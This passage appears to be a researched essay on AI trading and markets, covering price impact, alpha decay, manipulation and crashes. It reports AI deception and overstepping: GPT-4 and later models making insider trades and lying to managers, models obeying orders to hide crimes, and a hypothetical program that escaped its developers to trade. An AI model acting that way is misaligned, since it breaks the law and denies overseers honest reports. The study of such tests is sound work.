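| Order | Share of daily volume | Price movement by the end | Average extra cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 0.2% | 0.13% | $13,000 |
| $250 million | 25% | 1.0% | 0.67% | $1.7 million |

The average cost is two thirds of the final price movement because the trader buys the first shares before the price has moved much. The larger order is 25 times the size of the smaller one and costs 125 times as much. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) note in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that researchers usually observe the law for orders below about 10% of daily volume. The 25% row is therefore an extrapolation.

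*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) provides the best evidence, having followed every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange for nearly eight years. Across liquid shares, they measured an average power of 0.489, close to the 0.5 of a square root, and an average Y of 0.84. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) estimated Y at 0.69 for Apple. He had to infer which trades belonged together, and correcting for the likely bias lowered the estimate to 0.34.

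Trading slowly reduces an order's effect on the price less than one would expect. Bouchaud and his co-authors report that an order that makes up 0.1% of trading while it lasts moves the price about as much as an order of the same size that makes up 1% and finishes ten times sooner. Researchers still disagree about why this happens.

The law also sets a best order size. The value of a correct forecast grows in proportion to the order, but the total cost of impact grows faster, so beyond some point each extra share loses money. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a long-lasting forecast, the best strategy loses two thirds of the forecast gain to impact. If the share in the table is 0.6% too cheap, the trader should buy $90 million of it, or 9% of daily volume. Buying that much pushes the price up by the full 0.6%, at an average cost of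 0.4%. That leaves a profit of 0.2%, or $180,000, before the cost of selling. If the share is only 0.3% too cheap, the best order is $22.5 million and the profit is $22,500.

Halving the forecast therefore cuts the profit to an eighth, while doubling it multiplies the profit by eight, which favors very skilled traders. Hey and her co-authors found that traders who overestimate the cost of their market impact only earn less, but those who underestimate it can lose money even when their forecasts are correct.

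For a whole portfolio, these costs create a maximum useful size, or capacity. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) explains that capacity would be unlimited if costs grew only in proportion to trading, and that impact makes it finite. Strategies that trade less often have larger capacity. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) adds impact to a growth formula like Kelly's for a strategy in gold futures, and finds that growth rises with size to a peak, then falls. Renaissance's decision to hold Medallion at about $10 billion is consistent with such a limit.

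Backtests often leave all this out. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, tested five language models and seven simple rules on invented prices, first with nearly perfect order filling and then with delays and costs. In a volatile market with two assets, the two rankings had little in common, and the rule that ranked first with nearly perfect filling fell to sixth. The test was short and its error margins were wide, but a claimed Sharpe ratio of 2 means little unless we know how the backtest assumed orders would be filled.

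### Copying and decay

Even a small fund can't count on a steady Sharpe ratio. Grossman and Stiglitz model their paradox about costly research in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. In the model, more traders pay for information until the gain from it just covers the cost.

The profit available from mispricing therefore depends on what the typical informed trader spends on information. An AI that could do a team's research for a few dollars would keep nearly all of the gain that now pays for analysts. Once rivals could do the same research as cheaply, competition would shrink the mispricing to match the lower cost.

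Something like this has happened to published strategies. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 signals that researchers had reported to predict share returns. Compared with the original studies, returns were 26% lower in the period after the researchers' data ended and 58% lower after publication. The first fall could reflect flukes in the original studies, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the research. Some of the returns remained, and they held up best in shares that are hard to trade.

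Cheap computers may have had a similar effect. *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability*, a post on the blog Systematically Biased, notes that several kinds of quantitative strategy, including pairs trading, became much less profitable after the early 2000s, when computing power became cheap enough for many firms to search for patterns. US exchanges had just started quoting prices in cents, which may explain part of the decline.

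Strategies can also become less profitable without anyone copying them. Kurth, Eisler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Trend Still Your Friend?*, studied trend-following in about 100 futures markets. The fastest version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.84 from 1995 to 2009 and 0.12 afterwards. They reject overcrowding as the explanation because the money in trend-following funds peaked years after the profits had gone, and because returns stayed flat even when they assumed that trades were instant and free. They think fast market makers learned to withdraw their offers when they expected trend-followers to trade. The fall in the Sharpe ratio is only about two standard errors, so some of it may be chance.

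Any estimate of how much AI will speed up the decay is a guess. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, calculate that the half-life of a trading signal, the time in which it loses half its strength, has fallen from between five and seven years to 18 months. The figure comes from a model in which 70% of institutions use AI and their signals are strongly correlated, and Meng and Chen checked it against simulated data. Lu Wang also reported the figure to investors in a news story, *AI race may cut trading edges from 7 years to 18 months*.

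### The size of the profit pool

Trading profits above the market's return have to come from somebody else, so what the best traders already earn gives some idea of how much is available. Jane Street, probably the most profitable trading firm in the world, had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024 and about $17 billion in the first half of 2025. Citadel Securities had about $9.7 billion in 2024. These figures don't subtract salaries or technology costs, and they include pay for holding risky positions and serving customers as well as for forecasting.

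Fund managers seem to add less value than their fame suggests. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in 2015 that the average US mutual fund adds $3.2 million a year, in 2000 dollars, by beating the index funds its investors could have bought. At that average, 5,000 funds would add $16 billion a year.

A larger figure comes from what investors spend trying to beat the market. Kenneth French calculated in 2008 that Americans had been paying 0.67% of the stock market's value each year in extra fees and trading costs, compared with simply holding the whole market. On a market worth $60 trillion, that would be $400 billion a year. Fees have fallen since, and most of this money pays for failed attempts, so the figure is best treated as a generous upper estimate of what a better trader could take from existing traders.

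These figures don't include mispricings that nobody has yet found, but the square-root law allows a rough estimate that does. The estimate assumes a stock market with $1 trillion of trading a day, roughly the scale of the US market, and a system that can find a 0.6% mispricing in every share every day. With a daily volatility of 2%, finding those mispricings is about the same as guessing each share's next move correctly 65% of the time, slightly better than the professionals did with tomorrow's newspaper. With Y equal to 1, the system would make about $180 million a day, or $45 billion a year, before the cost of selling. If it were right 57.5% of the time, it would make less than $6 billion a year.

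The estimate is crude. If Y were 0.5, the profit would be four times as large, although the orders would then be larger than those the law is based on. Currencies, bonds and foreign shares would add more, perhaps several times more. But 65% accuracy on every share every day is an extraordinary assumption. A plausible maximum is therefore between tens of billions and a few hundred billion dollars a year, and I would not trust a more precise figure.

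A fund that starts with $1 million and grows 7.4-fold a year has about $3 billion after four years. If it can earn at most $45 billion a year, it reaches that limit in the sixth year and has roughly $160 billion after eight years. Without the limit, the Kelly formula gives nearly $9 trillion.

A system that earned $45 billion a year could give 4,500 people $10 million each annually, a fortune for any one of them. The sum matters much less to a large state. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $45 billion would cover less than three days of its spending. It is closer to the yearly military budget of a middle-sized power. That much money could do a lot of harm in the wrong hands, but it would not buy control of the world.

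### Superhuman skill and equally skilled rivals

One could object that these limits describe human traders, and for forecasting that objection is reasonable. Nobody knows how many mispricings a far better analyst would find, and profit rises steeply with the quality of the forecast. A far more capable system could also make slower bets, such as on which industries will matter in ten years. Slow strategies can handle more money because they trade less, but they also involve fewer independent bets, so by Grinold's formula their results depend more on luck.

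Greater intelligence is less likely to overcome market impact, because impact depends on how much other people are willing to sell. Sato and Kanazawa also measured the law separately for 1,293 active traders and found an average power of 0.493, with no clear sign that any group was exempt. The constant differed between traders, so a clever one might pay less. But if a system almost always won, fewer people would soon be willing to trade with it. Market makers who kept losing to it would quote wider spreads and offer fewer shares, and its profits would shrink along with the market's volume.

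The usual reply is that rivals would have similar systems. If prices are 0.6% wrong and a rival corrects half of the error first, the remaining profit is an eighth of the original. Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, prove a stronger result in a theoretical model: as more AI traders use the same learned strategy, each trader's profit falls to zero. The most sophisticated human traders in the model always beat the AI, but only because they have private information while the AI learns from prices alone. A system that did its own research would not have that disadvantage, but its profit would still fall as more traders used the same strategy.

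Rivals do not always compete profits away. Medallion kept its advantage for three decades while other firms tried to copy it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) simulated AI traders that learned by trial and error. They found that these traders could keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. A few similar systems might therefore share large profits for years, though thousands probably could not.

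The value of a lead also depends on how much money the system has when the lead begins. A large investment firm with sole use of a superhuman forecaster could reach the limits of the market almost at once. A program that escaped its developers with $1 million would have about $55 million after two years if it could borrow enough to bet at the full Kelly rate, and about $2 million with the leverage that an ordinary US share account allows.

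## Can trading algorithms manipulate markets?

Traders who cannot forecast prices better than anyone else can still make money by pushing a price to the wrong level and trading on the error. Market manipulation means doing this by giving others a false impression of supply, demand or value. It is hard to distinguish from legal trading because every large order moves the price and honest traders also hide their plans. An investor may legally buy a million shares in small pieces to avoid attention, but may not place an order only so that others will see it. The difference lies mostly in the purpose, which is hard to judge when the trader is a program that nobody told to deceive anyone.

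### Spoofing

Spoofing is misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Suppose someone wants to sell 500 shares when the best bid is $2.98. He adds bids for 20,000 shares at slightly lower prices, which look like heavy demand. Other traders raise their bids to $3.00, and he sells to them and cancels his own bids. He earns an extra two cents a share, or $10, so spoofing is worthwhile only if he does it very often or with much larger orders. The scheme backfires if a large seller sells into the false bids before he cancels them, and it has no effect on traders who ignore the order book. The exchange records every order and cancellation, so investigators can find the pattern years later.

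Navinder Sarao traded S&P 500 futures from his parents' house in west London. His program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so buyers almost never reached them. US authorities charged him in 2015 and linked him to the 2010 flash crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, agreed to give up $12.9 million and helped investigators with other cases. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

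Traders can spoof markets without a program. At JPMorgan Chase, they placed hundreds of thousands of false orders in precious-metal and US Treasury futures over about eight years, many by hand. In September 2020 the bank agreed to pay $920 million: $436 million in fines, $312 million to compensate the traders it had harmed, and $172 million in profits it had to give up. Those profits averaged roughly $21 million a year, very little for one of the world's largest banks, and the settlement cost more than five times what the bank had gained. In 2023 a judge sentenced two of its metals traders to prison.

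### Wash trading and pump-and-dump schemes

In wash trading, the same person is on both sides of a trade. The trades incur fees and earn nothing directly, but they make an asset look popular, which can attract real buyers or help a new cryptocurrency get onto an exchange. The method works badly where the exchange or its regulator knows who owns each account, so it is more common in cryptocurrency. In 2024 US prosecutors charged several firms that offered to fake trading volume, after the FBI created its own token as bait. One of the firms, Gotbit, used trading programs to fake volume and agreed in 2025 to forfeit about $23 million.

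In a pump and dump, a manipulator buys a thinly traded share or token, promotes it, often with false claims, and sells to the people who follow the advice. Without followers, the scheme loses money, because the manipulator's selling pushes the price back down and they have paid the spread and market impact on both the purchase and the sale. The scheme therefore depends more on persuasion than on trading skill. Language models can write persuasive messages cheaply, but they cannot ensure that followers buy before other holders sell.

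### False news

Someone can move prices without trading, by spreading false news. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1% within about three minutes, a loss of $136 billion on paper, and recovered a few minutes later when the agency denied the story. Trading programs that read headlines probably sped up the fall.

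On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread through Twitter accounts with paid verification marks. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after local fire officials said there had been no explosion.

Nobody is known to have profited from either episode, and the possible profit was small relative to the size of the trade. A trader who sold $10 million of S&P 500 futures just before the 2013 tweet and bought them back at the lowest price would have made about $100,000. The same trade in 2023 would have made $30,000. Leverage or options could multiply these sums, but the trader would have only minutes to close the position, and investigators would look first at whoever had placed such a bet.

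Small companies' share prices are easier to move, because fewer people can check a story about them. In 2013 a Scottish trader, James Craig, used an account that imitated a well-known research firm to post false reports that the technology company Audience was under investigation. The share price fell 28% before the exchange halted trading. Craig reportedly made less than $100 from the scheme, because his trades were small and badly timed.

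### Trading in one market to profit in another

The value of many options, a type of derivative, depends on a share index. A trader with a large enough position in such options can lose money moving the index and still make a profit overall. If moving an index by 1% costs $1 million in market impact and the options gain $5 million, the trader keeps $4 million. The scheme fails if other traders push the index back too soon, and it works only where the options market is large compared with the market in the underlying shares.

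In July 2025, India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty index. It said the firm had bought large quantities of bank shares and futures to hold up the index, while building much larger options positions that would gain when the index fell. According to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026), SEBI calculated that Jane Street had made 443.6 billion rupees on index options from January 2023 to March 2025 and lost 76.9 billion on shares and futures. SEBI treated 48.4 billion rupees (about $503 million) of the net profit as unlawful, barred the firm from the market and ordered it to deposit the money.

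Manipulation would be expected to produce a loss in one market and a gain in the other, but index arbitrage usually does too, and Jane Street says it was doing arbitrage. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026), its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the index's shares had sometimes risen when the firm was selling. The firm also points to two reviews in 2024, by the National Stock Exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department, that reportedly found no evidence of manipulation. These reviews don't fully clear the firm, because they covered only 16 and 17 of the 27 months in the order, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*.

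SEBI lifted the ban once Jane Street had deposited the money, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. Jane Street wants the tribunal to make SEBI release more records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI says the records are irrelevant because it does not allege that Jane Street colluded with those traders. The tribunal has heard the arguments and reserved its order, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. That order will concern the documents, so a ruling on whether the trades were manipulation will take longer.

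### Do learning programs discover manipulation?

In all these cases, people chose the strategy. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, worried that a program might learn to manipulate markets without being told to, by discovering that misleading actions create price differences it can exploit. Davey (2017), in *The Financial World of AI*, reports that Wellman's team had reproduced spoofing in simulated markets. Some of the simulated traders estimated an asset's value partly from the order book. A spoofer placed large bids just below the best one, prices rose, and the spoofer sold at a profit. But the researchers had written the spoofer's strategy, so the simulations show only that spoofing can be profitable.

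In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used reinforcement learning to teach a program when to spoof. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earn the most reward. Spoofing was already on this program's list of possible actions, so it only had to learn when spoofing was profitable.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (David Byrd, 2023) tested whether a trading program whose only goal was profit would learn to manipulate a simulated market. Byrd first wrote a program that spoofed, and trained a detector to recognise what it did. He then replaced the spoofing program with a learning program that could place and cancel ordinary orders. It settled on spoofing, which earned more than honest trading in this market. When Byrd reduced its reward whenever the detector responded, it spoofed less and still made money. A version that could not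 cancel orders also made money, and in its best form lost money on only 5% of days, by an average of $195.

Wellman's group later also studied cross-market manipulation. In 2023, Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Wellman gave a learning program a contract whose value depended on a benchmark price calculated from trades in a simulated market. The program learned to trade at a loss in that market because it gained more on the contract, which is essentially what SEBI accuses Jane Street of doing.

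In the most recent study, *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) simulated a market in which large orders move the price less per share than small ones do. A trader can profit in such a market by buying in small orders and selling in one large order. In an invented example, a share costs $10.00 and each purchase of 100 shares raises the price by one cent. After four purchases the price is $10.04, and the trader has paid $10.02 per share on average. He then sells all 400 shares at once, which lowers the price by only two cents, so he receives $10.03 per share on average and gains $4 before other costs. If the sale had lowered the price by four cents, he would have gained nothing.

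The program found strategies of this kind without any information about the formula behind the prices. When volatility was moderate, it did better than a conventional method that had the right formula but had to estimate its parameters. When volatility was high, neither method found a profitable strategy, because random price changes hid the effect of the program's own trades.

This is weaker evidence of spontaneous manipulation than it seems, because the program had to end with no shares and prices otherwise moved at random, so it could profit only by manipulating the price. The loophole may also not exist in real markets. Under the square-root law, four purchases in a row count as a single order for 400 shares, which would raise the price by about as much as the sale lowers it.

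### Collusion without communication

Traders can also distort prices by competing less. If several of them know that a share is too cheap, each one's buying uses up the others' profit. They would earn more together if all of them bought less. In this invented example, two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and each share bought raises the price by one cent:

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
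|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Only B holds back | 450 | 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Both do better by holding back, but each is tempted to cheat. People usually coordinate by talking and agreeing to hold back, which is illegal. Dou and colleagues showed how programs can coordinate without communicating, keeping their profits above the competitive level in simulations. Two programs traded a new asset in each period, and both could see its true value but not each other's orders. A market maker set the price from the total of all orders, including random ones from "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons.

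The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation, and updates one entry after each trade:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

A program picks orders at random at first, then gradually shifts to the order it estimates to be best. Across 1,000 simulations at each level of noise, the programs earned less on average than a perfect cartel would.

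When there was little noise, the programs learned to punish cheating. If the price rose only modestly after good news, both programs had held back, and they continued to do so. If it rose sharply, one of them had probably bought too much, and both traded aggressively for a while before holding back again. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and Dou and colleagues call it collusion through "artificial intelligence". The strategy also requires enough investors who ignore news about the asset, because without them prices reveal too little about what the other program did.

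When there was a lot of noise, the programs colluded through what the paper calls "artificial stupidity". A program might place a large order and lose heavily because noise traders happened to buy at the same moment. It then lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky large order has no lasting effect, because the program keeps placing large orders until the estimate falls to a realistic level. Both programs therefore end up trading too cautiously, and both do well because their rival does the same. At either noise level, prices reflect less information and other investors pay more to trade.

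The main objection is that real markets do not stay the same for long enough. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second of stock market trading, that would take between about 3 and 8,000 years. Hao Yang, who discussed the paper by Dou and colleagues at a workshop, asked whether anyone trains a trading program for that long and pointed out that market conditions would change in the meantime. Dou and colleagues reply that firms first train programs in simulated markets, where a whole experiment takes at most six hours on a large computer. This answers the objection about time, but a firm's simulation would also have to imitate its rivals' programs well.

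Newer methods learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that more advanced programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about two trading days at one period per second. However, these programs set product prices, which is easier than trading because there is no noise trading to interfere with learning. In 36% of the simulations, the programs punished price cuts severely enough to make them unprofitable.

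More realistic markets may also make collusion harder. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) simulated a market based on data for ten US shares. As the number of programs grew, each program's experiments disturbed the prices the others were learning from, and the programs traded too aggressively, which is the opposite of colluding. These programs could not see the results of past trades and so could not punish one another, which means the study does not refute Dou and his co-authors. Still, it suggests that a simple market with only two programs favours collusion, and Dou and his co-authors also found that collusion weakened as they added traders.

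Language models can collude as people do, by sending each other messages. Investigators could read these messages if they were in plain English. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes a simulated market with five buyers and five sellers, all of them language models. The sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Pressure to make more profit increased the collusion, and regulatory oversight reduced it.

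### GPT-4 and the insider tip

Insider trading is a separate offence from manipulation, but it raises the same question of whether a program will break the law for profit. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 act as a trader at an invented firm. A manager wrote that the firm was in trouble and needed better results. GPT-4 looked for promising trades and found none, and then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had already been warned that insider trading was against company policy.

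GPT-4 bought the shares in about three quarters of the runs. In most of those runs, it told the manager that the trade was based on market analysis, although its private notes mentioned the tip. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually answered no.

That model is now long out of date, and the result was not always easy to reproduce. One of the researchers behind *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a test of whether models would misuse customers' money, described failed attempts to repeat the first part of the experiment before a later success. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran a much larger repetition on seven openly available models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families, with instructions that ranged from ethical to ruthless:

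| Share of all runs | One model | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Made the insider trade | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Also hid the reason and kept hiding it when asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |

A model that made the trade nearly always lied about it. Teams did worse than single models, perhaps because responsibility for refusing was split among the members. The setup may also have contributed, since one member's job was to pass on relevant "public and private" market signals, which is close to an instruction to share the tip.

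After Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading, the teams' rate of insider trading fell from 68% to 37%. A further round of training cut persistent lying from 80% to 3% in one high-pressure condition with ethical instructions. All seven models are fairly small and date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

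Related tests on other models show wide differences between developers. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), 12 of 16 models followed instructions to cover up crimes for company profit in at least half of the runs, while four resisted, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), eight models received ambiguous reports of safety problems. When told to maximise profit, they recommended informing the company's board in 60.5% of cases, down from 74.4%. Three of the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, dismissed the risks only slightly more often than before. An ordinary business instruction can therefore make a model more careless, but developers can evidently prevent this.

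Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to inferring intent from the GPT-4 result. The researchers supplied the role, the pressure and the goal, so GPT-4 may just have continued the story plausibly. A system that tossed coins to decide whether to trade and whether to confess would also trade and deny it a quarter of the time, without meaning to deceive anyone. This is a fair criticism of claims about the model's intent, but it matters less to the firm, which would have made an illegal trade and received a false report either way.

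### Whose intent counts?

Intent matters a great deal in court. The main US rule against insider trading, Rule 10b-5, bans fraud in connection with buying or selling securities but does not mention insider trading. Manabat (2026), in *Artificial Insider*, explains how courts derived the ban from duties of trust. An insider owes a duty to the company's shareholders, and an outsider may owe one to the source of the information. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant acted knowingly or, in most courts, at least recklessly. US law also defines spoofing in futures markets as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel.

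When a person designs a trading program, its design can prove intent. In 2015, the futures trader Michael Coscia became the first person convicted of spoofing in the United States. He was convicted partly because his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act like a decoy. Programmers themselves are harder to convict. Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for Sarao, went on trial in 2019. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

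When a program learns to spoof, as Byrd's did, there is no instruction to spoof for investigators to find. Its developer asked for profit, and its owner may have seen only the results. The program cannot be a defendant, because it is not a legal person. Its owner could still be guilty if the staff noticed the pattern and let it continue. Regulators can also penalise a firm for failing to supervise its systems, though usually less severely than for fraud. Manabat found no US statute or SEC rule on insider trading by AI as of May 2026 and advises firms to write their own policies. A retail customer who tells an agent to make money is in a similar position to these firms but has no compliance department.

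The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a false signal about supply, demand or price, whatever the trader intended. A regulator can therefore fine a firm for such orders even when its program learned to place them, although criminal charges still generally require intent.

The legal gap is wider for collusion, because antitrust law looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, and the programs in the simulations of Dou and his co-authors had neither. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that the word "collusion" therefore does not apply. That is a reasonable point about the word, but other investors would pay the same higher costs whatever it was called. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of earlier research, covers the concern that firms could avoid liability by leaving the collusion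 to a learning program.

In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed that firms keep the source code of their trading programs available for inspection. It dropped the plan in 2020 after the industry objected. Source code would reveal little about a learned strategy anyway, because such a strategy consists of millions of numbers instead of readable rules. In 2023 the US senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced a bill that would have made anyone who deploys an AI model liable for its breaches of securities law unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them, but Congress did not pass it.

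In February 2025, SEBI, India's securities regulator, made the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of any AI tools they use. Two months later, the Bank of England warned that trading programs might learn, without their managers intending or noticing it, to manipulate markets or even to make a crisis more likely because crises are profitable.

Holding firms responsible regardless of intent gives them a reason to look for such behaviour before regulators do. It also exposes them to penalties for conduct they could not reasonably have foreseen, which is why the "reasonable steps" in the Warner and Kennedy bill matter. A firm can already take one such step against spoofing by running its program in a simulated market and checking its orders with a detector like Byrd's. Collusion is harder to test for because it appears only when the program interacts with rival programs.

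## What happens when trading machines fail or move together?

Trading programs can also disrupt markets without manipulation, when one has a fault or many sell at the same time. Fast markets had serious accidents of both kinds between 1987 and 2012, and most of today's safeguards date from those accidents.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones average fell 22.6%, its worst day ever. Many people blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy that pension funds used to limit their losses. An insured fund sells shares, or more often index futures, as the market falls and buys them back as it rises.

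In a simplified version, a fund with $100 million aims to keep at least $90 million, so its program keeps the fund's shares at five times the amount by which its total value exceeds that floor. The fund starts with $50 million in shares and the rest in safe debt. If shares fall 10%, the fund loses $5 million and has $5 million left above the floor, so it should now hold $25 million in shares. It still holds $45 million in shares, so it sells $20 million worth.

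One fund can safely sell as prices fall because others will buy. But by October 1987, portfolio insurance covered at least $60 billion of shares, and the same fall in prices required all the insured funds to sell. Their selling pushed the price of futures below the value of the shares. Index arbitrage programs then bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which lowered share prices and triggered more selling by the insured funds.

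Economists still disagree about how much of the crash this explains. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, who had developed portfolio insurance, pointed out that the insurers sold only about one in 500 US shares that day, which seemed far too few to cut prices by a fifth. Markets also crashed in countries with hardly any portfolio insurance.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, reply that the usual estimates of market impact come from individual shares and do not apply to a whole market. In their theory, all markets work alike but run at different speeds. If trading in index futures runs 225 times as fast as trading in a typical share, selling 5% of one day's futures volume is like selling 5% of the share's daily volume every day for 225 days. By this method, the insurers' sales should have lowered prices by about 17%, roughly half of the 32% fall that Kyle and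 Obizhaeva count for the whole crash. If they are right, portfolio insurance was a major cause but not the only one.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative funds that hedged their purchases with short sales lost heavily, although the S&P 500 ended the week slightly higher. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% in a week, and the bank and other investors put in $3 billion to support it.

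The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the week with a simple strategy that buys shares that have just done badly and sells short those that have just done well. It lost 1.2%, 2.8% and 2.9% on three successive days, then gained 5.9% on Friday. A fund with $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for each dollar of its own would have lost about 25% by Thursday evening. It would have ended the week down about 7% if it kept all its positions, but would have missed the recovery if its lenders or its own risk limits forced it to sell on Thursday.

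Khandani and Lo suggested that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that other funds also owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares that those funds had sold short. The other funds lost money, and some cut their positions, which spread the losses further. Khandani and Lo inferred this from prices, since nobody has published how much each fund sold. Kyle and Obizhaeva left the episode out of their study for that reason.

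The funds had searched the same data with similar methods, so they found many of the same trades without needing to copy one another. None of them could see how much of the market's money was in those trades.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow lost about 1,000 points, mostly in less than five minutes, and recovered nearly all of it in the next 15 minutes. No news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within about four minutes, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin report in *The Flash Crash* (2016).

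*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), starts with an order from a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed. At 2:32 p.m. the company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

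A target like that normally keeps an order small relative to the market, but high volume doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The extra volume made the program sell faster. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

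By 2:45 the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

The trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Many market makers had withdrawn their real offers and left only placeholders at absurd prices, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Some small investors had standing orders to sell if a price fell to a certain level, and those orders were matched with the placeholders. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

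Economists accept most of this sequence but disagree about what caused the crash. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every account that traded the E-mini. High-frequency firms traded during the crash much as they had on the three days before. Together, the short-term middlemen never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. A 2014 version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

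Normally, arbitrage traders buy cheap futures in Chicago and sell a fund that holds the S&P 500's shares in New York, so buyers in both places absorb a large sale. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* presents evidence that this arbitrage broke down, which left the seller with only the buyers in Chicago.

Aldrich and colleagues find the official account consistent with their data. They doubt that Sarao's spoofing could have caused the crash, because large orders far from the market price had almost no effect on later prices. They also found that reports of trades in the S&P 500 fund arrived later and later as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to carry a warning label, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, or the delays may just have been a result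 of heavy trading.

The size of the order is not enough to explain the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva compared it with four other large sales:

| | Amount sold, as a share of an average day's volume | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 1929 | 265% | 46% | 25% |
| Crash of 1987 | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Sale three days after the 1987 crash | 2.3% | 6% | 22% |
| Société Générale's sale in 2008 | 28% | 11% | 9% |
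| Flash crash of 2010 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5% |

Brokers and banks spread the sales of 1929 over several weeks, and prices fell less than the theory predicted. The two smallest of the five sales were also the fastest, and prices fell much further than predicted before they bounced back. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that sales as large as the one in 2010 happen several times a year, but they usually don't cause a crash because the sellers take longer. Speed is the most convincing explanation for the differences between predicted and actual price falls, though five cases cannot prove it. Yueshen, however, wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause of the 2010 flash crash is not understood.

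### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

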